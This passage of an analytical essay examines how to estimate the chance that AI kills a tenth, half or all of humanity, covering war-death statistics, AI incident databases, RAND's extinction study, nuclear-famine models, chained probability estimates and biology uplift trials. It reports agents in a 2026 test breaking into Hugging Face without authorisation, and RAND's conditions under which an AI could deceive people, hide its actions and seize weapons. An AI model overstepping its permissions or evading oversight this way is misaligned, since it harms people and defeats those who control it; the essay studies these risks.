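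Nobody knows at what death toll the curve for war deaths must bend, either. In one set of estimates in *How bad could a war get*, any given war has a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people, which makes such a war about 1.2% likely by 2100. A critic objected that a war would be unlikely to continue once 90% of people were dead. The post's reply is that with modern weapons there is no longer an obvious limit below extinction. That is a reason to keep the possibility open, but it doesn't support the 1.2% estimate.

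Clauset extrapolates a median wait of 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths, but he told Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar "Long Peace" Is Fragile* that nobody should use such figures as predictions. If the pattern of the last 200 years had held through all of human history, a war that size would probably have happened already, so the pattern must have changed at least once. It could change again, in either direction.

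### Which past events resemble AI

A forecaster who wants a base rate for AI has to decide which past events belong in the count, and no choice is clearly right. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. Freitas-Groff's wide range of starting probabilities for extinction, described above, comes from it. His main candidates, with his weighted average for each over fifty years, look like this:

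| Class of past cases | What he measured | Average | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Share of other species driven extinct | 6.7% | Species die out for biological reasons that may not apply |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 3.9% | The answer depends heavily on the starting assumption |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | A faulty car is unlike a misaligned AI |
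| Current AI systems | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0.07% | The extrapolation is hard to defend |
| Known threats such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% | An asteroid has no goals |

The top figure is more than a thousand times the bottom one. Much of the disagreement about AI is about which class to choose. People who think of advanced AI as a new species will start near the top, and higher than people who think of it as a product, before either group has looked at any evidence about AI.

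Past inventions do little to constrain the estimate of extinction risk. No invention has caused human extinction, so the observed rate is zero. Freitas-Groff avoids an estimate of zero by using a standard statistical prior that in effect adds half an extinction and half a survival to the record. If people have made seven threatening inventions, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is 0.5 ÷ 8, or about 6%. If they have made eighty, it is 0.5 ÷ 81, or about 0.6%. The tenfold difference comes entirely from how he sorts and counts inventions.

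Critics call this sort of argument reference-class tennis, because each side can keep offering the comparisons it prefers. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are still more plausible than others, and that it helps to see which ones a high or low estimate depends on. I think he is right, and his own exercise supports this, since its high estimates of extinction come mainly from comparisons with what humans did to other animals.

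A more basic problem with using his classes here is that he measured extinction and control over resources, and he says his extinction measure leaves out falls in population. So none of his figures is a base rate for AI killing a tenth or half of humanity and leaving the rest alive.

Some people have applied the war curve to AI. In one online exchange, a forecaster's numbers implied a 6% chance that AI would cause extinction within ten years. A critic replied that the exponent averages 1.60 across studies of war deaths, so only 10<sup>−1.60</sup>, or 2.5%, of catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity should kill everyone. On that reasoning, a 6% chance of extinction would require an impossible 239% chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity.

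The critic used the wrong exponent. The 1.60 in those studies describes the probability of a war with exactly a given toll. The argument needs the probability of a war with at least that toll, for which the exponent is one lower, or 0.60. Of the catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity, 10<sup>−0.60</sup>, or 25%, would then kill everyone, so a 6% chance of extinction implies a 24% chance that at least a tenth of humanity dies. That is high but possible, so the curve doesn't refute the forecast. It would imply an 18% chance of a catastrophe on that scale with survivors.

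The forecaster rejected the curve altogether, for much the same reason as Levin, and put the chance that AI kills around a tenth of humanity in the next ten years at more like one in a thousand. Power laws tend to describe mixtures of many different events that can stop at any size, as wars do. The historical curves are a reasonable place to start if AI makes ordinary wars and epidemics more frequent, but they provide no information about a conflict with an AI that plans to win. The war data therefore support neither the claim that an AI takeover would cause mass death but leave survivors, nor the claim that a takeover is improbable.

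### Deaths involving AI

AI already has a small record of fatal incidents. For *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three public databases in April 2025 for incidents in which an AI system contributed to a death or nearly did. One of them, the AI Incident Database, held about 1,000 incidents of all kinds at the time.

Robots made up the largest group, with more than 50 incidents. Well over 30 of these were fatal accidents with self-driving or partly self-driving cars, mostly Teslas, and in many cases nobody could establish whether Autopilot was on. About 15 involved robotic weapons or other military uses, but a human operator made the decision to attack in almost all of them. The two possible exceptions were a drone attack in Libya and Russia's use of one type of drone in Ukraine.

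The other incidents were less direct. Some people died after following a navigation app's directions, and in two cases people suspected that conversations with a chatbot had driven somebody to suicide. Tuovinen also found systems meant to protect people that may have harmed them, such as a gunshot detector that prompted a police raid in which a teenager died. He did not aim for a complete list, and he sorted the incidents alone, so the totals are rough. Some of the robots in the databases, including most industrial ones, ran on ordinary programming without AI.

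Even for incidents with one or two deaths, the number of cases attributed to AI depends on the rule used. The databases contain perhaps two cases if an AI system must have chosen to kill, and dozens if it need only have been part of the chain of events.

A much deadlier case came in 2026, when a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February. American forces were using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cited press reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude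 at the time, and Amodei said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

If the wrong target came from an old map that a person would also have trusted, AI may have added only speed. If officers would have caught the mistake at a slower pace, the speed may have caused the children's deaths. Only the Pentagon's records could settle which happened. For claims about mass death, the case is most useful as evidence of one mechanism, which is that people can approve AI-assisted strikes faster than they can check them. It is weak evidence about the size of death tolls, because a million deaths would be more than 8,000 times this toll.

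OpenAI's July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face killed no one. According to the newsletter Big Technology, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to exploit security gaps in the site while pursuing a goal in a test. The intrusion is more worrying evidence than a car crash because the agents found their own way to do something nobody had authorised. But it falls well short of showing that AI could kill large numbers of people. The agents broke into a website, and the newsletter describes talk of what they might do with robots as speculation for now.

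These incidents are too few to extrapolate to much larger ones, and a car that fails to detect a lorry has little in common with an engineered virus. Freitas-Groff fitted a curve to earlier AI incidents and extended it to much larger ones, as Marani and colleagues did with epidemics. This gave the 0.07% in the table above, but he called the fit tenuous and poor.

### What four quiet years show

In the four years since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, AI has not caused an event that killed a million people. Four years is too short a record to be strong evidence of safety, though sceptics sometimes treat it that way.

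| Chance of a million-death AI event each year | Chance of four years without one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 96% |
| 5% | 81% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 32% |
| 53% | 5% |

Four years without a catastrophe would be almost certain if the yearly risk were 1%, and would still happen about two times out of three if the yearly risk were a very dangerous 10%.

Statisticians use the rule of three for such cases. If an event has not happened in n years, then with 95% confidence its rate is below about 3/n per year. The 3 comes from solving for the rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no events in n years. After four years the limit is 3/4, or 0.75 events per year. At that rate, the chance of at least one event in a given year is about 53%, not 75%, because some years would have more than one. Four years without an event therefore rule out almost no estimate that anyone seriously holds. Lowering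 the limit to 1% a year would take about 300 years without an event.

Only five wars from 1940 to 2003 had at least 26,625 battle deaths, and many scholars have taken this as proof that the world became more peaceful. But when Clauset simulated a world in which the risk of war never changed, 62% of the simulations had a stretch at least that long and that peaceful. He estimates that the pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years to be good evidence of a change, so a four-year record is very short by comparison.

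The rule of three also assumes that every year carries the same risk, which is doubtful for AI. Even for epidemics, Marani and colleagues found that the number per year varied ninefold over time. The AI systems of 2026 can do far more than those of 2022, and Hubinger's warning was about systems that don't exist yet. Both he and someone who expects no catastrophe at all would have predicted four years without one. The record is evidence against the view, in 2022, that a million deaths from AI were more likely than not each year, since four years without them would have had at most a 6% chance if that were true.

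## Scenario studies that trace a path from AI to mass death

There is no record of AI causing mass deaths, so researchers often use scenarios to study whether it could. They choose one cause, such as nuclear war, and list the steps that must all happen before people die. They then ask what might stop each step, because one reliable safeguard anywhere in the chain would prevent the deaths. In the false alarm described earlier, for example, the officers might recognise the mistake, or the president might refuse to launch.

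A scenario study can show that an outcome is physically possible and identify which safeguards matter most. Estimating how likely the outcome is requires a probability for every step, which most scenario studies don't provide.

### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the RAND physical scientist who proposed the project, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and all three began as sceptics. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. One convincing scenario would have refuted it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

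The RAND team examined three possible causes of extinction, starting with nuclear war. AI might lead to one if a government gave it a part in launch decisions, if it deceived the people who make those decisions, or if it gained unauthorised control of the weapons. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. The team "could find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction," according to the report's text as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

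The team was less sure about pathogens. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually rebuild the species. He thinks AI could probably help somebody design and spread something even deadlier. The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, so an AI would have to find and kill them by other means. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility."

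The third cause was deliberate climate change. The team thinks ordinary carbon emissions would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and last for centuries. Vermeer estimates that a quantity of these gases weighing less than the plastic people make each year could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat that could falsify the hypothesis, but adds that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect."

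The RAND team concluded that an AI could cause extinction only if it met all four of these conditions:

- It has the goal of causing extinction.
- It controls the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
- It can persuade people to help and hide what it is doing for long enough.
- It can keep running after the people who maintain it have died.

Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally, so he does not dismiss extinction as absurd. He opposes halting AI development because that would mean giving up large benefits to avoid a very uncertain danger. He recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, watching for pandemics and funding AI safety research.

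Critics object that a superintelligent AI would have no reason to limit itself to three methods that RAND's researchers thought of, which is a fair objection to treating the study as proof of safety. The report allows for combinations of methods. For example, a pathogen would not need to be more than 99% lethal if nuclear strikes followed on the places where survivors gathered. Critics also say that an AI that had taken control of the world could kill the remaining people slowly, by any means, so the speed and reach of one weapon would matter much less. How many people an AI would kill after a takeover is a separate question with its own evidence.

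### What RAND's findings imply for 10% or 50%

Vermeer writes that the team was "interested only in a complete wipeout of our species." Global catastrophe and societal collapse did not count, so the study contains no estimate of the chance that AI kills a tenth or half of humanity. Readers can still check whether its four conditions apply to a death toll of that size.

| Condition for extinction | Does a toll of 10% or 50% require it? |
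|---|---|
| Goal of causing extinction | No. An accident, or a terrorist's smaller goal, could be enough |
| Control of physical systems | Not always. People who have been deceived could launch the weapons themselves |
| Persuading people and avoiding detection | Not if a government or terrorist group already wants to attack |
| Running without people | No. The deaths could come before the machines fail |

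The obstacles that RAND relied on most also matter far less for claims of mass death short of extinction. Isolated villages make extinction by disease very difficult, but they hardly affect whether a tenth of humanity dies. A disease that infected half of all people and killed a fifth of those infected would kill 10% of humanity without reaching any remote islands. RAND's conclusion about nuclear war is compatible with billions of deaths, and Vermeer calls such a war "cataclysmic."

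The study therefore doesn't show that AI could not kill billions of people, or that it probably will. The team didn't estimate how likely a government is to hand launch decisions to an AI, or how likely a terrorist is to complete every step of an attack. Deliberate warming adds little to a forecast for the next few years, because the gases would take time to build up and the heat would take time to kill people.

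RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) includes events that would set back civilization around the world without ending it. RAND produced the assessment after Congress passed a law on global catastrophic risks in 2022.

### How many people a nuclear war could starve

The best-developed estimates of a death toll between 10% and 80% of humanity come from studies of famine after nuclear war. Black smoke from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that normally washes smoke out of the air. The smoke would block sunlight for years, so crops would fail far from any explosion.

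*Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) reviews this research, to which Robock and Xia have contributed for years. In 2022, Xia, Robock and colleagues linked a climate model to models of crops, fish and livestock to calculate how much food each country would have in the second year after a nuclear war. The table below assumes that countries have stopped trading food and used up their stores, and that people eat half of the grain now fed to animals. It also assumes that each country's food goes to as many people as it can keep alive, and that everyone else gets none.

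| War | Smoke (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food after two years | Share of the 6.7 billion people modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| India and Pakistan, 250 weapons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| United States, Russia and others, 4,400 weapons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

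On these assumptions, a war between India and Pakistan could kill a tenth of humanity, but killing half would take a war nearly as large as one between the United States and Russia. Nearly all the deaths in the larger wars come from hunger. A forecaster who counted only deaths from the bombs would put even the largest war in the table below 10% of humanity.

Robock and colleagues now estimate that famine after a war between the United States and Russia would kill about 6 billion people, using a figure adapted from a 2023 paper. The increase since their 2022 study probably reflects population growth more than any change in the model. When the 2022 study assumed that households wasted no food, as the newer figure does, 76% of people starved. That was 5.1 billion out of 6.7 billion, and the same share of today's population is about 6 billion.

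The largest uncertainty is how people respond. In the 2022 study, the war with 47 million tonnes of smoke leaves 2.5 billion people without food. In the most optimistic case, people eat all the grain now fed to livestock, waste nothing and share food equally around the world, and there is enough for everyone. The study did not include new crops or foods that need no sunlight. Researchers at Penn State, whose model of corn harvests PreventionWeb reported, suggest storing seeds of faster-growing varieties that tolerate cold. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines whether the United States could feed itself with no farming or fishing. It uses the United States because the country has unusually large food stores for its population and many kinds of industry, advantages that most countries lack.

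Other omissions make the estimates too low. Robock and colleagues list the loss of fertiliser, seeds, transport and workers, as well as fallout and increased ultraviolet radiation. These harms would overlap, so adding their separate tolls would count some deaths twice. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates about 17,000 extra skin-cancer deaths over a century in one scenario, but about 1,100 after allowing for the people whom famine would have killed first.

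The results also depend on how much smoke the fires make, and the rival team that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, led by Reisner, expects less. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) lists fire and smoke among the most uncertain parts of the whole sequence, along with how people and economies would react, and adds that uncertainty accumulates along the sequence. According to the Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, the National Academies committee divided the problem into consecutive steps so that researchers could work on the weak ones. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

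This research supplies both arguments needed for a claim of mass death with survivors. Deaths could reach billions because blocked sunlight would reduce food production, but they would stop short of extinction because Australia and New Zealand would lose much less of their food production than northern countries. The models begin after the weapons have exploded and contain no AI, so the claim that AI would cause the war needs separate evidence.

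### Walsh's ranking

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, ranked five routes to extinction in September 2026, in response to the warnings of Coxon and Hubinger. CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* reprinted his article. From least to most probable, they are:

1. A superintelligence kills everyone in some way that people cannot imagine.
2. An AI pursues a badly chosen goal, such as making paperclips, and uses up everything people need.
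3. An AI makes and releases a biological weapon.
4. AI starts a nuclear war.
5. AI destroys jobs, trust and relationships until society breaks down and can no longer support human life.

Walsh gives no probabilities. He orders the list from vaguest to most precise, and argues that this is also the order of probability. Adding detail to a scenario cannot make it more probable, because more things have to happen. "AI causes a nuclear war by deceiving a president" cannot be more likely than "AI causes a nuclear war". A detailed scenario may have better evidence behind it because it can be easier to check, but the detail itself is not evidence that the scenario will happen.

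Walsh's article is about killing everyone, but his remarks on nuclear war are the most relevant to smaller tolls. He writes that the remaining weapons are "still enough perhaps to take out half of us", through famine rather than blast. Robock and colleagues expect the largest war to kill about three-quarters of humanity, and Walsh doesn't explain how he arrived at his lower figure. Half is a reasonable summary of published estimates, which run from a few percent to 80%, but it has less support than any row of the table above because he doesn't base it on a stated war or set of assumptions.

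Walsh also finds it reassuring that nuclear stockpiles have shrunk, while Robock and colleagues describe a growing arsenal. Both are right, but about different periods. ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the peak at more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, compared with about 12,500 in recent years, and the number has begun to rise again.

Walsh is less confident than Khlaaf that keeping nuclear systems off the internet helps prevent AI from starting such a war. The computer worm Stuxnet damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, and investigators think somebody carried it in on a USB stick.

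He is more optimistic about disease, because viruses that spread easily are typically less deadly. There are exceptions, such as smallpox, which spread for centuries and killed roughly three in ten of the people who caught it. The tendency also comes from natural evolution, so it may not hold for a designed pathogen. His argument is strong support for the claim that killing everyone would be very hard, but it is weaker evidence against a death toll of 10% of humanity.

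### A chain with invented probabilities

The false-alarm scenario can show how forecasters estimate the probability of a chain of events. The example claim is that, within ten years, a mistaken AI warning starts a nuclear war that kills at least 10% of humanity. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and each assumes that the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Invented probability |
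|---|---|
| A nuclear-armed state relies on AI to interpret missile warnings | 50% |
| The system reports a serious attack that isn't happening | 10% |
| The officers on duty fail to catch the mistake | 20% |
| The country's leader orders a launch | 20% |
| The war burns enough cities to darken the sky | 40% |
| The resulting famine brings the toll to 10% of humanity | 50% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.04%, or one chance in 2,500, even though no step has a probability below 10%. The method's ability to produce such a small number from moderate ones is both its main attraction and its main danger. Anyone can make an outcome look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and giving each one a moderate probability.

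Only the last two steps depend on the death toll. Almost any nuclear exchange that hit cities would kill a million people, even without famine. If 95% of launches led to that many deaths, the probability of the whole chain would be 0.19%. Killing half of humanity would take a much larger war. With 15% and 40% in the last two rows, the probability falls to 0.012%. Evidence about AI in warning systems bears on the first four steps, so it supports all three claims equally, while evidence about smoke and food changes their relative probabilities.

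The calculation goes wrong if a forecaster estimates each step separately and ignores that the steps tend to happen together. In a severe international crisis, sensors are busier, tired officers are readier to expect an attack, and a leader is readier to launch. A forecaster who sees a 25% chance of a tense decade and a 75% chance of a calm one should therefore estimate the probability of each step under both conditions.

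| Step | Tense decade | Calm decade | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious false warning | 28% | 4% | 10% |
| Officers miss it | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Leader launches | 50% | 10% | 20% |

The averages are the same as before, but the chance that all three steps happen rises from 0.4% to about 1.8%, because almost all of that chance comes from the tense decades. The full chain now gives 0.18%, more than four times the original answer. The 20% figures were wrong because a false warning is a sign that the decade is tense. Once one has happened, the chance that officers miss it is 38%, and if they miss it, the chance of a launch is 47%. Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each one is conditional on the earlier steps.

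A chain describes one route to a disaster, and other routes add to the total risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that any of four routes could kill 10% of humanity over the same decade. The chance of a disaster that size is 0.18% from a false alarm, 0.1% from a war that an AI causes by deliberately deceiving a leader, 0.5% from a terrorist using an AI-designed pathogen, and 0.3% from an ordinary war that turns nuclear because of fast AI-assisted fighting. If the four are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.9982 × 0.999 × 0.995 × 0.997, or about 98.9%. The chance of at least one is therefore a little under 1.1%, about six times the chance from the false alarm alone.

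Correlation has the opposite effect here. If the same crisis would cause several of these disasters at once, they overlap, and the total probability is smaller. The total must lie between the probability of the most likely path, 0.5%, and the sum of all the paths, 1.08%. A single scenario's probability is therefore a minimum for the whole risk, provided that the estimate is right. A critic who shows that one scenario is improbable has addressed only that scenario, and a proponent should not keep adding vague paths without evidence for each.

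### Ranges instead of single numbers

Nobody knows the exact chance that officers would miss a false alarm, so a range of 2% to 38% might be more honest than a single figure of 20%. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation, examines how using such ranges changes the result.

The essay uses a six-step model that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published in 2021. For the essay, 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of them self-described experts, estimated the probability of each step, assuming that somebody builds artificial general intelligence.

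| Step, assuming the ones above | All 42 | 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use such systems | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately orders the AI to cause a catastrophe | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
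| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| All six | 18.7% | 29.6% |

The essay includes the third step because it concerns only AI that is out of control. When the author asked directly for the overall probability, the average answer was 23.2%, fairly close to the 18.7% from multiplying the probabilities of the steps.

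The author then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulations and 50% or more in about 5% of them. The geometric mean of the results (the 5,000th root of their product) was 1.6%. The author presents this as the best estimate, and it is less than a tenth of the original 18.7%.

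The same thing happens in the false-alarm chain. Give each step two equally likely values with the same average as before:

| Step | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|
| State relies on AI | 20% | 80% |
| False warning | 1% | 19% |
| Officers miss it | 2% | 38% |
| Leader launches | 2% | 38% |
| Enough cities burn | 10% | 70% |
| Famine brings the toll to 10% | 20% | 80% |

The 64 possible combinations give probabilities from about one in 60 million to 1.2%. Their geometric mean is about 0.0014%, or one in 71,000, and 54 of them are below 0.04%. A single very low value makes the whole product tiny, and high values elsewhere cannot make up for it because no probability can exceed 100%.

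The simple average of the 64 answers is still exactly 0.04%, because the average of the products equals the product of the averages when the uncertainties about the steps are independent. Nearly half of that average comes from the one combination in which every step takes its high value.

The simple average is the right number for forecasting whether the disaster will happen. The reader in an earlier example thought it equally likely that the risk of extinction was 10% or 0.1%. If 2,000 worlds were divided equally between the two cases, about 100 disasters would happen in the first thousand and one in the second, which is 101 in 2,000, or 5.05%. A reader who bet at the odds given by the geometric mean, 1%, would lose badly.

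The essay borrows its method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humanity has seen no sign of alien civilizations. If a coin toss decided whether there were ten billion such civilizations or none, the average would be five billion, but the chance of none would be one half. The average number is therefore a poor guide to the probability that none exist. In the AI problem, the quantity being averaged is already a probability, so the analogy fails at the step that produces the 1.6%. The essay's author acknowledges that the simple mean stays close to the Future Fund's own estimate of 15%, and that people could argue about whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds.

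The method also combines one person's answer to the first step with another person's answer to the second. If worried respondents tend to give high answers throughout, this removes a real correlation. Keeping that correlation would usually raise the average and widen the spread of results.

The essay is more convincing about the spread. It shows that a group's 18.7% figure can come from answers that imply a small risk in most combinations and a very high one in a few. Finding out which of these describes the real world is therefore valuable, and the essay identifies the fifth step, whether people could contain a misaligned AI, as one of the most informative to study. The experts and the other respondents also differ most on this step. None of this gives a number of deaths, because permanent disempowerment does not imply any particular death toll.

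### When the model itself may be wrong

Ranges allow for uncertainty about the numbers in a model, but not for the possibility that the model is wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg dealt with this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. Physicists had calculated that the chance was minute. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out that such a calculation gives the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The underlying theory, the simplified model or the arithmetic could each contain a mistake. The full probability is:

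P(disaster) = P(disaster, if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster, if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an analysis puts the chance that nuclear war ends humanity at one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk is 1%. The reader's total risk is then about 0.000001 from the case where the analysis is sound, plus 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, from the case where it is flawed. That is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A refined calculation of one in a billion would barely change the total, which could fall much only if someone checked the argument itself.

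Larger estimates are much less sensitive to model error. If an analysis gives a 20% chance of some disaster, and there is a 1% chance that the analysis is flawed, the true figure lies between 19.8% and 20.8%, whatever the risk is in the flawed case. Model error therefore matters most for claims that something is almost impossible, which in this debate are usually claims about extinction. It also matters for mass death when someone multiplies a long chain of probabilities and gets a tiny result. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance that the false-alarm chain is badly wrong, and a 1% risk if it is, should raise the estimate from 0.04% to about 0.14%.

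Walsh's least probable scenario, in which a superintelligence does something nobody can imagine, belongs in this second part of the sum. So does the complaint that RAND examined only three causes, because more precise findings about those three would not reduce the chance that a fourth exists.

The argument's weakness is that it needs an estimate of the risk in the flawed case. In the example above, the reader made that number up, and choosing 0.01% instead would give a total of about one in 500,000. Used carelessly, the formula can make any imaginable danger look serious. The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions. RAND's conclusion that a nuclear war would leave survivors rests partly on the limited number of warheads and the ash they could produce. Xia and Robock start from crops and calories instead, and expect far more smoke than their critics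 do, yet their model also leaves well over a billion people alive. A nuclear war could kill everyone only if both arguments were badly wrong. There is no comparable pair of independent arguments that an engineered pathogen would kill less than a tenth of humanity.

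## Experiments on what people can do with AI help

Researchers can study an engineered pathogen more directly than the other three proposed causes, because some of the steps towards making one happen at a desk or a laboratory bench. They cannot run an experiment that ends in mass death, so they test whether AI makes one step towards it easier. Most have tested whether people with little training can plan or carry out difficult biology with an AI system's help.

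Uplift trials usually compare people allowed to use only the internet with people also allowed to use a chatbot. They don't test the other conditions for mass deaths, including whether anyone wants to attack, whether the police would stop them, and how far a disease would spread.

### Trials of written plans

Two trials from early 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, because they tested models that are several generations old. OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students tasks about planning a biological threat, some of them with help from GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. RAND had 36 people with varying expertise write attack plans. Scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with another. None of the differences in either trial was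 statistically significant.

AI companies also began their own trials, and Anthropic's results changed within about a year. In 2024 it found no evidence that Claude helped people with basic laboratory procedures, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026). In a later trial, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. Those who used Claude 4 models scored higher and made fewer serious mistakes than those who had only the internet. Anthropic then turned on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people who had a basic scientific education.

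Earlier uplift studies typically had only 8 to 10 participants, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). With five people in each group, one unusually able volunteer can produce most of the difference between the groups.

Anthropic ran a larger trial with 33 biologists who had doctorates and reported it in its *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is the report on tests and risks that a company publishes with a new model.) Participants earned 64% of the available marks with AI help and 37% with the internet alone, a difference too large to put down to chance. But the graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

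The evidence that AI helps people write better plans is therefore fairly good, at least for experts. But a plan can score 64% and still fail if it lost marks on a step that everything else depends on.

### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on hands-on work comes from Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and 76 to use the internet alone. The main measure was how many people finished three core tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic code. The trial used a harmless virus.

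Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes in total, the trial gives little evidence about whether AI helps. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

AI seemed to help modestly on the less demanding measures. In a task that involved growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI lowered the success rate. The trial is reasonable evidence against a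 very large effect from those models on those users. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) casts doubt on some people's view that the result proves tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire only by doing something, protects the world from amateurs. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks, looking at a decision that participants could make entirely on a computer before one of the laboratory tasks.

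| AI users in that task | Original count | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Got as far as the decision | 60 | 60 |
| Made a choice that could have worked | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded in the laboratory | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate after a workable choice | 21% | 41% |

According to the original count, nearly everyone chose correctly but most then failed at the lab work. In the new count, about half had already chosen wrongly before they started the lab work, often after bad advice from a model. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

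The 41% is probably too high as an estimate of how the others would have done, because people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. But the reanalysis weakens the trial as evidence about current models, because some of the difficulty that seemed to come from people's limited manual skill came from the software, which has since changed.

### Tests against expert virologists

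A cheaper kind of test leaves out novices and compares the model with experts. The best-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what went wrong in laboratory experiments. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models.

Expert virologists average about 22% on this test. The score is low partly because a question may list up to ten statements, and the answer must pick out every correct one. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask a colleague, which is not how virologists usually work.

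Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices a range of difficult biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no scientific background and did the written questions, and the other 47 did the programming tasks. With AI, participants were about four times as accurate as with the internet alone. Experts had also answered four of the question sets, and novices with AI beat them on three. The models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the novices were not getting as much from the models as they could have.

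Some of the models that took these tests were also used in the laboratory trial. In mid-2025, o3 could outscore most virologists on a test, but people with access to it and other models mostly failed to finish three laboratory tasks. Both findings can be true because a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. A test score is therefore not a measure of what an untrained person could do in a laboratory with the model's help.

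### The newest models

Trials of 2025 models don't measure what late-2026 models can do, and the main evidence on the newer models is in the companies' system cards. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

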